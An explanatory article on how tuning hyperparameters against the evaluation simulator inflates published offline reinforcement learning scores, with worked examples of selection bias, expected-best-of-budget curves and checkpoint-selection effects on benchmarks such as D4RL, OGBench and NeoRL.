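# How hyperparameter tuning against the test environment inflates offline reinforcement learning results

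## What offline reinforcement learning is and where its hyperparameters come in

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without interacting with the environment during training. In ordinary, or online, reinforcement learning, the program learns by acting, observing the result and adjusting. Many published offline RL scores still depend on access to the environment, because researchers use it to choose hyperparameters (the numbers fixed before training starts). They train a method many times with different hyperparameters, run the resulting policies in the same simulator that will produce the final score, and keep the setting that does best. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes this tuning as frequent, extensive and mostly undocumented.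 The resulting scores reflect both the method and a search in the environment, which is not possible in the settings offline RL is meant for.

Some vocabulary first. At each time step the learner is in a state *s* (a robot's joint angles and speeds, say), takes an action *a*, and receives a reward *r*, a number for how good that step was. A policy π is the rule that maps a situation to an action. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one episode, meaning one run from start to finish, and the average return over many episodes is the policy's true quality:

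$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big]$$

The dataset is a list of transitions (*s*, *a*, *r*, *s′*), where *s′* is the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced these transitions, such as a human operator, an old controller or a mixture of both.

Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list healthcare, education, robotics, inventory management and autonomous driving among the fields where offline learning would be useful. Live trials in these fields are expensive or dangerous. A half-trained policy makes mistakes, and in a hospital or on a road those mistakes can hurt people. An online learner also needs new data every time its policy changes, whereas an offline learner can use the years of records that hospitals and vehicle fleets already hold.

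### Why the policy has to stay near the data

The simplest use of such records is behaviour cloning: supervised learning of the dataset's actions, with no use of reward. For numerical actions, training minimises the squared error

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

where 𝒟 is the dataset. Cloning copies the bad along with the good, so it does poorly on recordings of mixed quality, as *Expert or not?* (2025) points out. Offline RL uses the rewards to do better. It can favour the stronger parts of the data, and it can join parts that no recording joins. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, give the example of a maze: one recording goes from A to B, another from B to C, and together they contain what a policy needs to get from A to C.

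To tell good parts from bad, most methods learn a value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), an estimate of the return that follows from taking action *a* in state *s* and obeying the policy afterwards. Training fits *Q* to the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The reward *r* and the next state *s′* come from the data. The action π(*s′*) comes from the policy, and it may be one that nobody ever took in that state.

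Suppose the recordings show only gentle steering at a certain bend, which earns a return of 50, while a hard turn would earn 20. The neural network still estimates a value for the hard turn, and with no recording to constrain it, that estimate could be 90. Policy training looks for the action with the highest estimated value, so the policy moves to the hard turn, and the false 90 enters the targets for the states leading up to the bend. Choosing the maximum favors overestimates. Underestimates do less damage because the policy merely avoids those actions. An online learner would try the hard turn, get the poor return and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it.

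Fujimoto and Gu call this extrapolation error in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). According to *Improving TD3-BC* (2022), the overestimates compound during training and can make learning collapse completely.

The usual remedy is to hold the policy to the data. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, write the generic loss for the policy network (the "actor") as

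$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-Q(s,\tilde a)+\alpha\,F(\tilde a,a)\big]$$

where *ã* is the action the policy takes in state *s*, *a* is the action in the dataset, and *F* is a distance between them, often the squared difference. Training makes this loss small. The first term pulls towards actions with high estimated value, the second towards actions that somebody actually took. The number α is the regularisation coefficient, and it sets the exchange rate between the two.

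### One hyperparameter, too small and too large

A simple example shows what α does. Suppose there is a single state, the recorded action is 0, actions range from −1 to 1, and the learned value is *Q* = 2*ã*. With squared distance, the loss is −2*ã* + α*ã*², which is smallest at *ã* = 1/α. At α = 10 the policy chooses 0.1, which is close to cloning the recorded action. At α = 2 it chooses 0.5. At α = 0.5 the formula gives 2, which is out of range, so the policy chooses the maximum, 1. If the true return peaks at 0.5 and drops steeply after that, α = 2 is the right setting, but no one could tell that from a dataset with no actions near 0.5.

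Fujimoto and Gu ran this experiment with their algorithm TD3+BC, which adds a cloning term to the online algorithm TD3. Their coefficient multiplies *Q* instead of the distance, so a larger value ties the policy less closely to the data. The default is 2.5. Scores hardly differed between 2 and 3, but on some tasks they fell at 1, which is closer to imitation, and at 4, which is closer to pure reinforcement learning. Without the cloning term, the algorithm did badly except on some datasets of random behaviour.

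Performance is fairly insensitive to that hyperparameter, but more sensitive to others. In one test, Tarasov and Katzschmann reduced their own distance term to one of its components. Retuning the term's coefficient, with nothing else changed, then raised the average score over six tasks from 7.4 to 18.7, still far below the full method's 63.7.

An α that works well for one task may not suit another. With actions between −1 and 1, the squared distance in each dimension cannot exceed 4, while the size of *Q* depends on the scale of the rewards. Fujimoto and Gu therefore divide *Q* by its average magnitude, which removes the difference in units. The best α still depends on the data. Expert recordings favour staying close to the recorded actions, while random ones favour moving further from them, and the person tuning may not know which kind they have.

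α is one of several hyperparameters, along with network depth, batch size, learning rate and when to stop training. A configuration is a choice of value for every hyperparameter. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) found that raising another hyperparameter, the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.999 was vital on one family of maze tasks, where the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal.

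### Why there is no validation set

In supervised learning, researchers standardly choose hyperparameters using a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. They train a model with each candidate setting, measure its error on the validation set, and keep the setting with the lowest error. They then report the chosen model's error on a separate test set. This requires no new data, because the correct label of a held-out example doesn't depend on the model's output.

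Offline RL has no direct equivalent of a supervised validation set. A researcher can hold back a tenth of the recordings and measure how closely each policy reproduces their actions, but this cloning error does not measure the return, which is the quantity of interest. A policy has to depart from the recorded actions to improve on them. Once it takes a different action, the rest of the recording shows what followed the recorded action instead.

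Off-policy evaluation tries to bridge this gap by estimating a policy's return from data that other policies collected. In 2020 Fu and colleagues judged it not yet reliable enough for a benchmark. They pointed to a 2017 contest on placing online advertisements that used data from the company Criteo. Although the dataset was of unprecedented size, the estimates varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

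Fu and colleagues chose simulators for evaluation and called the choice a compromise. Simulators gave the field accurate and repeatable scores, but they also gave everyone choosing hyperparameters access to the test environment. Fujimoto and Gu looked at two leading algorithms of the time, CQL and Fisher-BRC, and found no mention of a training/validation split in either paper. They concluded that the designers had probably made their implementation choices with the evaluation datasets in mind. They inferred this from what the papers left out, but it is hard to see what else the choices could have been based on.

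### The benchmarks and their scores

D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released, is still the default benchmark. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of a million steps, with a simulator for evaluation, and several datasets can share one simulator. For the simulated walking robots, "medium" data come from a policy whose training stopped early, and "medium-expert" data mix medium data with expert data. For a simulated robot hand, "human" data are 25 demonstrations per task, and "cloned" data mix demonstrations with the output of a policy that imitates them.

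Returns differ wildly in size between tasks, so D4RL rescales them:

$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{J(\pi)-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}}-J_{\text{random}}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, *Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the random and expert returns as −280.18 and 12,135. A policy with an average return of 6,000 therefore scores 100 × 6,280.18 / 12,415.18, or 50.6. The expert is a trained agent for the walking robots, a hand-designed controller in some mazes, and an estimate of the maximum possible score in others. Scores above 100 are common.

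Minari is a newer library of 338 datasets from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement learning software. D4RL depends on simulator versions that nobody maintains any more, and *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) regenerated its tasks on current software. Scores on the new versions are not always comparable with scores on the originals. Minari also has its own walking-robot datasets, with stronger experts. Its HalfCheetah expert's return is 1.34 times that of the D4RL expert, so the policy that scored 50.6 above would score about 38 there if the random return is about the same.

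*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) has 85 datasets in eight types of environment, including mazes, robot-arm puzzles and drawing. It is mainly for goal-conditioned learning, in which a policy receives a target state and has to reach it. The score is the success rate averaged over five goals. Fixing one goal turns a task into ordinary offline RL, which yields 410 single-task variants. Each dataset comes with a separate validation dataset that helps with checking prediction errors, but measuring the success rate still requires running the policy in the simulator.

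### From a grid of configurations to a printed number

Tarasov and Katzschmann document their tuning unusually well, so *ReBRAC-v2* is a good paper to follow from start to finish. Its main result is an average score of 74.8 over ten OGBench categories of five tasks each, compared with 52.3 for the next-best method. The policies ran in the simulator at three stages, and the counts below follow from the paper's settings.

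| Stage | What the stage settles | Policies run in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a shared recipe | Networks, optimiser, training schedule and more, from about 600 proposals | One seed on each of 6 tasks per proposal: about 3,600 |
| Coefficient grid | Two regularisation coefficients, from a 4 × 4 grid | 16 settings × 4 seeds on each of 10 tasks: 640 |
| Final scoring | The printed number | 5 new seeds on each of 50 tasks: 250, for 50 episodes each |

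A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run. The first two stages used the simulator's returns to select configurations, and only the third used them purely for measurement. Training was strictly offline because every policy update used recorded data, but the paper acknowledges, "Selection uses simulator returns and is environment-assisted".

The last stage used new seeds, which matters because part of any winner's lead in a search comes from lucky training runs, and that luck does not carry over to new ones. On the 40 tasks that played no part in either selection stage, the method averaged 74.1 and its closest rival 54.2, so the lead does not come from the selection tasks alone. Those 40 tasks do share their datasets and environments with the tasks used for tuning. A hospital could not have carried out the first two stages at all, and the 74.8 measures what the method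 achieves after some 4,200 trial policies.

Other researchers use the simulator at different points. Tarasov and colleagues, in the 2023 predecessor, tuned two coefficients over four seeds and then reported results on D4RL from ten unseen seeds, always using the last checkpoint (the policy as it stood when training ended). Fujimoto and Gu ran ten test episodes every 5,000 steps during a million steps of training, or 2,000 episodes per run, and averaged the last ten tests instead of picking one. Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint over the whole of training, so they also use the simulator to choose the stopping point. They acknowledge that such scores are optimistic.

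### When the reward comes from preferences

All of this assumes the dataset contains a reward for every step. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward, but people can easily say which of two attempts they prefer. Preference-based RL infers the reward from these preferences. Shin, Dragan and Brown do this entirely offline in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023). They take pairs of short segments from the dataset, ask which is better, fit a reward network to the answers, and run offline RL with the learned reward.

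The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the sums of the learned rewards over two segments. The model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

$$P(1 \succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the sums are 3 and 2, this is 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. Equal sums give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both sums leaves the 73% unchanged. Training adjusts the reward network to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

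The reward network has its own hyperparameters. Shin and colleagues, for example, compare two ways of measuring the network's uncertainty and two rules for choosing which pairs to show. The offline RL step adds α. Because the learned reward has its own scale, a value of α that suited the original reward may no longer work. The aim is still a high return under the true reward, which the learner never receives. On the benchmarks, researchers measure that return in the simulator.

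## How reporting the best of many runs raises a score

Suppose a researcher trains sixteen configurations of a method, tests all sixteen policies in the simulator and reports the highest score. A factory that adopts the method will probably get a lower score than the one reported, for two separate reasons.

The best score among the sixteen configurations can overstate what the factory would get for two reasons. First, the winning configuration may really be better than the other fifteen, but the researcher learned which one it was by running them all. The factory can't do that, so it may well choose another. Second, the top score is subject to selection bias. Measured scores are noisy, because training depends on the seed and a test covers a limited number of episodes. The top configuration is usually both good and lucky, so it tends to score lower when it is trained and tested again.

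Retraining the winner with fresh seeds removes the selection bias, because the new runs played no part in the choice and their average is an unbiased estimate of the winner's true score. The choice of configuration still depends on information from the test environment, however. Tarasov and Katzschmann's score of 74.8 comes from new seeds, but it belongs to a configuration that nobody could have found without the simulator.

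### Luck on its own

To isolate selection bias, suppose sixteen configurations each have a true score of 60, and each measurement has a standard error of 5. Choosing among them cannot improve the true score.

The expected best measurement follows from a short argument, which *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) sets out. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one measurement is at most *x*, and *f*(*x*) its density. All *n* independent measurements are at most *x* with probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and so its average:

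$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n f(x)\,F(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

For normally distributed noise and *n* = 16, the integral gives an expected best score 1.77 standard errors above the mean, or 60 + 5 × 1.77 = 68.8. With four configurations it would be 65.1, and with a hundred, 72.5. A rival method with the same true score, run only in its default configuration, would average 60, so the table would show a lead of almost nine points between two equal methods. More seeds reduce this gap slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. The expected best of sixteen would then be 64.4.

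In practice, configurations do differ, so the best score reflects both real differences and luck. If true scores vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 5, the measured scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 and the best of sixteen averages 72.5. Half of the variance is noise, so on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is luck, and its true score averages 66.2. Rerunning the winner with new seeds would lower its reported score to that level on average, but this is still 6.2 points above the average for a user who picks one of the sixteen at random.

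What counts as luck also depends on whether the claim is about a trained network or a method. A network that happened to train well will still perform well when deployed. Only noise in the test episodes inflates its score, and testing it on new episodes removes that inflation. But researchers nearly always use benchmark tables to make claims about methods. Such a claim is about how well the next training run will do, so checking it requires training again with new seeds.

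*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out that no unbiased estimator exists for the highest true mean in a set of noisy options. The highest measured average is too high on average, while choosing on one set of runs and scoring on another gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the choice sometimes misses the best option. In the mixed example, the best of the sixteen true scores averages 68.8, and the fresh-seed estimate is 66.2. For a reader deciding whether to trust a method, an underestimate is much less harmful than an overestimate.

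### The expected best of *b* policies

Information from the test environment is harder to remove, but we can measure how much of it a score contains. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) proposed doing this by counting the policies tested online. A researcher trains *N* policies, one per configuration, and may run only *B* of them, the online evaluation budget, in the real environment before choosing one. The usual benchmark score corresponds to *B* = *N*, and the strictest offline setting to *B* = 1. Many real users are somewhere in between, such as a company that might have room for a few A/B tests. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore report the expected best score at every budget, a curve they call expected online performance.

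The technique comes from natural language processing, where computation was the scarce resource. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) ran fifty random configurations each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on a sentiment task. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy when the budget was fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did when it was larger. A paper that reported only the best of each model's fifty runs would have shown the neural network winning, but not that logistic regression did better on small budgets.

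The formula needs only the *N* scores that the search has already produced. Sort them from lowest to highest, *v*₁ to *v*_N, and draw *b* of them at random, putting each back before the next draw. A single draw is at most *v*ᵢ with probability *i*/*N*, so all *b* draws are at most *v*ᵢ with probability (*i*/*N*)ᵇ. The maximum is exactly *v*ᵢ when all draws are at most *v*ᵢ but not all are at most *v*ᵢ₋₁. Multiplying each score by that probability and adding up gives

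$$\hat\theta_b=\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^{b}-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^{b}\right]$$

If five policies have true scores of 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, then at *b* = 1 every weight is 1/5 and the result is the plain average, 50. At *b* = 2 the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the result is 61.2. One extra evaluation raises the result by 11.2 points, even though the policies are the same and their true scores contain no noise.

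Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's final formula has an extra factor of 1/*N* in front of the sum. The factor must be a slip, because it would turn the average of 50 into 10, and the original formula in *Show Your Work* doesn't have it.

A user who can test two policies wouldn't test the same one twice, so drawing without putting back is arguably closer to practice. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, give that version:

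$$\hat u_b=\sum_{i=b}^{N} v_i\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{b-1}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

The fraction is the share of sets of *b* policies in which *v*ᵢ is the highest. Its numerator counts the ways to choose the other *b* − 1 policies from the *i* − 1 below it, and its denominator counts all sets of *b* policies.

| Budget *b* | With replacement | Without replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 61.2 | 64.0 |
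| 3 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| 5 | 72.6 | 80.0 |

Tang and colleagues proved that the estimate computed with replacement is too low on average, while the one computed without replacement is unbiased. In one of their simulations, with 25 trials, the low estimates ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that bias isn't the only thing that matters. In their simulations, the unbiased estimate varied most from one search to the next, and the estimate with replacement had the smallest average squared error. They also repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 from a hundred real trials of each of two models. The unbiased estimator favoured the model that was worse over all hundred trials more often than the other estimators did.

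They ran that last test at *b* = *N*, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score in the sample. So the result also applies to the common practice of comparing two methods by their best runs. Of the three estimators compared, the highest score got the order wrong most often.

### Where the order flips

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov applied the idea to results that Qin, Gao and colleagues had published in *NeoRL* (2021). That paper introduced a benchmark with more cautious data than D4RL's, on the grounds that operators of real systems rarely experiment. Qin's team trained each algorithm with a grid of hyperparameters, ran each final policy for 1,000 episodes and reported the best result. They also released the individual scores, which the curves require and few research groups release.

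The next table gives the expected best return on Hopper, a one-legged robot. A random policy earns 5 and the expert earns 3,294. BC is behaviour cloning, CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't support, and the rest are other offline RL algorithms.

| Algorithm | *B* = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 15 | All | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 | 30 |
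| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 2,507 | 15 |
| BC | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | – | 2,062 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | – | 1,795 | 12 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | – | 1,668 | 12 |
| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 46 | 63 | 78 | 30 |

A conventional results table would contain only the "All" column, where CQL beats behaviour cloning by 653 points. But behaviour cloning leads by 21 points with one evaluation and by 107 with three. With four evaluations, CQL scores 2,161, still slightly below the 2,179 that behaviour cloning reaches with three. CQL overtakes it between five and eight evaluations. The order of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four and eight evaluations.

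The figures at *B* = *N* exactly match the "All" column, which Kurenkov and Kolesnikov describe as what a paper would report, meaning the best score. Drawing with replacement would give an estimate below the best score, so the table appears to use draws without replacement, unlike the paper's formula. If so, behaviour cloning's three returns were about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179.

Unequal grids distort the "All" column further. CQL's final lead over PLAS is 325 points, but CQL had 30 tries and PLAS had 15. At 15 tries each, the lead is 96 points, so about 70% of the apparent advantage comes from searching longer. On another NeoRL task, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found that the number of configurations even changed the ranking, with BCQ ahead of PLAS when both had at most 13 and PLAS ahead from 14 on. Readers can't see this when a paper reports only a single score, as is usual.

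The meaning of the *N* column isn't entirely clear. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov describe it as the number of hyperparameter settings. But Qin and colleagues list four settings for BCQ and five for PLAS, while the table has 12 and 15, three times as many. They list no grid for behaviour cloning, and the table has three. The entries may therefore be settings multiplied by three seeds. If so, behaviour cloning's rise from 1,794 to 2,179 is due only to chance differences between three training runs of one configuration, and CQL's rise combines better settings with luckier seeds. The curve would still describe what a user gets by testing three finished policies and keeping the best one, but as evidence about methods it would mix the effects of settings and seeds.

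Behaviour cloning remained strong in these data even with the full grid search in the simulator. Qin and colleagues compared it with six offline RL methods on 51 tasks, and the methods failed to beat it in 153 of 306 comparisons. CQL was the clear exception, beating behaviour cloning on 84% of tasks. In the 2022 version of the paper, Qin and colleagues call scores from online selection an upper bound on what an algorithm can do, and observe that real projects train many policies but may deploy only one or two.

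### Finance, energy and industrial control

The NeoRL grids differed in size and the data came from someone else's search, so Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also ran their own experiments with equal budgets. They used three simulators. FinRL simulates trading 30 stocks using historical prices. CityLearn simulates controlling hot and chilled water storage in a group of buildings to smooth their electricity demand. The Industrial Benchmark simulates controlling equipment such as gas turbines, with heavy noise and delayed rewards.

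For each simulator, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov trained an online algorithm until it stopped improving and saved two or three policies of different quality during training. These policies produced datasets of 99, 999 or 9,999 recorded episodes, with no random actions added. They then trained behaviour cloning, CQL and TD3+BC on the data, drawing configurations at random from ranges found in earlier papers. They averaged each configuration's score over three seeds and 100 test episodes and expressed it relative to the best policy that had collected the data, so 0% means matching that policy and +5% means scoring 5% higher. This baseline is more useful than random behaviour to anyone who already has a working controller.

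The pattern from the robots largely held, with behaviour cloning competitive at small budgets and CQL often overtaking it at larger ones. In the 2021 workshop version, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov estimate that a user would have to deploy around seven CQL policies to find one that beats behaviour cloning on the energy task. In one case from their conference slides for *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, CQL needs a budget above eight, and four CQL policies are enough to improve on the existing policy by 5%.

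The *Code Release for Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* trains 30 configurations and averages three seeds for each before taking any maximum, so each unit of budget on the horizontal axis represents three trained policies. Averaging reduces the effect of luck on the curve, which helps when comparing methods, but a company that trains one policy per configuration would see more scatter.

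The curves also depend on the range of hyperparameters, which weakens the case for behaviour cloning somewhat. Behaviour cloning's search space had 24 combinations and no discount factor. CQL's had 3,072, plus a discount factor anywhere between 0.9 and 1. If the draws were uniform, nine in ten gave a discount factor below 0.99, which makes distant rewards count for very little. A practitioner with one deployment would start with published defaults rather than a random configuration. CQL might look better at *B* = 1 if Kurenkov and Kolesnikov had done the same, although published defaults also come from somebody's search in a simulator.

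Equal budgets therefore don't make a comparison fair by themselves. A researcher who quietly removes the bad values from a grid raises the whole left side of the curve, but can only know which values are bad from earlier evaluations. To interpret a curve, a reader needs to know the grid and how it was chosen.

The formula also assumes that the user picks policies at random. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tried three ways of using recorded data to rank policies before running them, but none was consistently best. Random picks were often competitive, particularly at small budgets. Ranking the policies breaks the independence that the formula relies on, so estimating the curve then requires repeating the whole search several times and averaging the results. A later protocol uses a bandit algorithm to decide which policy to run next, shifting trials towards those that have done well.

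Finally, the curve reflects only the best of the *b* policies and leaves out what happened while the others were running. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this limits its use where a bad trial is dangerous. Evaluating CQL eight times on Hopper causes some simulated falls, but evaluating an untested treatment policy eight times could harm patients, so only the left edge of the curve, where *b* is smallest, applies there.

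### Choosing the best moment within a run

A training run produces many policies, and most researchers test the current one at regular intervals to draw a learning curve. If they report the highest point on that curve, they are again taking the maximum of many noisy measurements. With tests as frequent as Fujimoto and Gu's, one run gives 200 candidates, and sixteen configurations give 3,200. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so the bias is smaller than it would be with 3,200 independent draws, but it adds to the bias from choosing a configuration.

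*CORL* (2022) introduced a library of offline RL implementations whose project page lists two scores for each method, one for the last policy and one for the best policy during training. Comparing the two shows the size of the effect. The averages below cover nine D4RL tasks with walking robots and three mazes where a ball must reach a goal.

| Method | Robots, last | Robots, best | Mazes, last | Mazes, best |
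|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 50.4 | 70.2 | 1.1 | 18.7 |
| TD3+BC | 76.5 | 84.8 | 62.0 | 149.3 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 84.7 | 33.7 | 126.1 |
| AWAC | 79.4 | 87.8 | 121.9 | 172.3 |
| IQL | 81.6 | 86.3 | 46.2 | 112.0 |
| SAC-N | 83.5 | 95.6 | 141.3 | 151.5 |
| ReBRAC | 89.7 | 93.0 | 96.8 | 170.0 |
| EDAC | 92.9 | 96.4 | 82.6 | 162.3 |

Every method scores higher when its best policy is reported instead of its last, but the gains vary widely. On the robot tasks, ReBRAC gains 3 points and behaviour cloning gains almost 20. Methods whose performance swings most during training benefit most, because larger swings produce higher peaks. SAC-N is the extreme case, with a last policy that scores 41 on one Hopper dataset and a best policy that scores 102. Across the robot tasks, it moves from behind ReBRAC to ahead of it, and AWAC similarly passes IQL. In the mazes, SAC-N drops from first place to fourth because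 the other methods gain more.

The greater danger is a table that mixes last-policy and best-policy scores. TD3+BC trails IQL on the robots whether one compares their last policies or their best, but TD3+BC's best policies score three points higher than IQL's last. The CORL maintainers warn that papers don't always specify which score they report, so a researcher who copies a rival's numbers from an earlier paper can mix the two by accident.

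Here too, part of the gain is real, because some policies get worse when training continues and a user who knew where the peak was would do better by stopping there. The rest is luck in the test episodes. Running the saved checkpoint again on fresh episodes would separate the two, but it wouldn't help an offline user, who has to choose when to stop without seeing a learning curve.

*Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) collects the tests from the last tenth of training over five seeds and reports the tenth percentile, a value that nine out of ten of those tests exceed. This score measures how badly a policy could perform if training stopped at an arbitrary point in that period. It deliberately penalizes unstable methods, because a practitioner who deploys one policy risks getting a bad one. Qin and colleagues and Kurenkov and Kolesnikov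 both follow a simpler rule for offline RL methods, which is to always score the last policy. This also removes the choice of which policy to score, but somebody still had to fix the length of training, and may have done so after looking at learning curves.

Another option is to use the recorded data to choose the checkpoint. *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a rule based on the cloning loss, which measures how far the policy is from the recorded actions. Training stops when the loss rises, and the user keeps the checkpoint with the second or third lowest loss. With the second lowest, the method averages 87.6 on the walking robots and 69.1 on a family of ant mazes. Applying the rule requires no simulator, but the rule still depends on information from the test environment, because the preference for the second or third lowest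 loss comes from observing how the loss lags behind online performance.

Where researchers have plenty of separate tasks, they can choose settings or checkpoints on some and report results on others. Two papers on training language models from October 2026 do this. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) uses a development set to choose among six checkpoints and fixes the choice before using the test set. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), on agents that work in a command-line terminal, selects checkpoints on validation tasks and uses the benchmark only for reporting. It applies the same rule to its own method and to every baseline, so a baseline that deteriorates late in training is still evaluated at its earlier peak. Offline RL researchers could similarly choose settings on one group of environments and report scores on another. That would keep lucky picks from raising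 the score, but it helps a user only if the settings that suit one environment also suit the next.

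## The case for tuning in the simulator and disclosing it

Even a method scored on environments that played no part in its tuning has to be tuned somewhere, and there is a good case for doing that in the simulator. A benchmark measures what an algorithm can learn from a dataset when its hyperparameters are well chosen. Choosing them without access to the environment is a separate problem. Suppose a new algorithm scores 30 with its first configuration and 80 with another. A benchmark that recorded only the 30 would make a good algorithm look poor because of, say, a badly chosen learning rate. Once the 80 is reported, other researchers know the algorithm is worth having and can work on finding the right configuration from the data.

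Leaving the settings alone doesn't make a comparison neutral either, because an old method's defaults may be out of date. ReBRAC, the 2023 method of Tarasov and colleagues, kept the basic principle of TD3+BC but improved other design choices, such as network depth and the discount factor. Its final policies beat TD3+BC's by 13 points on CORL's walking robots. A new method that beat TD3+BC by ten points in 2022 might therefore have owed its entire lead to TD3+BC's outdated settings.

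On this view, a fair comparison gives every method an equal hyperparameter search and reports all the values tried, the tasks and seeds used to choose among them, and the rule used to select the final values. Readers can then decide how much of a method's lead to discount.

### How the tuning rules changed

The early benchmarks had stricter tuning rules than the papers that used them. In D4RL, Fu and colleagues designated some tasks in each domain for tuning and others for the final scores. RL Unplugged, a collection of datasets that DeepMind and Google researchers released the same year, also allowed tuning in the environment on only some tasks. The tuning tasks were meant to serve as a validation set.

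But method papers went on to tune on each dataset they scored. Tarasov and colleagues searched for ReBRAC's coefficients separately on every D4RL dataset, and Tarasov and Katzschmann still do this for its successor, ReBRAC-v2. They try 16 pairs of coefficients with four seeds on each of 14 D4RL datasets, so they run 896 policies in the simulator before the final scoring. The final scoring uses new seeds, which removes the lucky runs, but the coefficients are still fitted to the dataset that produces the score.

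OGBench allows a compromise because its single-goal tasks come in families of five that share an environment and a set of recordings but differ in the goal. A researcher can tune on one goal and reuse the settings for the other four. Tarasov and Katzschmann do this, tuning on the benchmark's default task in each family. Ghanem and Ghogho (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tune on two tasks out of five with four seeds, a protocol they attribute to QAM, the method they extend.

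Both papers keep the tuning tasks in the reported average. Ghanem and Ghogho's scores for individual tasks give an idea of how much that can matter. On a robot-arm puzzle, their method averages 56 and the best version of QAM averages 37. The lead is 28 points on the two tuning tasks but under 13 on the other three. Tuning may not be why the leads differ, since both methods had the same tuning tasks. Three tasks are also very few, and the results on them vary widely: the new method loses one by 13 points and wins another by 43. Still, the smaller lead is the better guide to how the methods would compare on a new goal.

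Tuning tasks can also fail to separate good settings from bad ones. In Ghanem and Ghogho's other domain, where a robot arm rearranges three cubes, the finished method scores 0 on both tuning tasks, so they can hardly have helped in choosing the settings. The method's average of 5 comes entirely from a task that was not used for tuning.

Some papers still tune on every task. In *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose two temperatures separately for each task, and one of them ranges from 0.05 to 10 across OGBench. They took the scores for competing methods from earlier papers. Their method averages about 66 over ten OGBench families, against 54 for DriftQL, the method it builds on. But because they tuned on every task, readers can't check how much of the 12-point lead would remain on a task not used for tuning.

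Hao and colleagues release the chosen settings with their code, and the paper gives the range of values but not the number of trials. Its compute total of about 131 GPU hours excludes the search. They report half an hour per run on OGBench, so even 16 settings with a single seed on each of the 50 tasks would take 400 hours. The search could easily have used more compute than the total they report.

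### ReBRAC-v2 as a worked example

Tarasov and Katzschmann come much closer to the ideal. They looked for a shared recipe using Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to choose the next configuration. The search covered 29 hyperparameters, including the optimiser, the number of critics (networks that estimate *Q*) and the discount factor. They tested 576 configurations on six difficult OGBench tasks, for a total of 3,456 runs.

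After that, only two regularisation coefficients could change. One rewards the policy for giving a high probability to the recorded action, and the other penalises the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Tarasov and Katzschmann chose both on the default tasks of the ten families.

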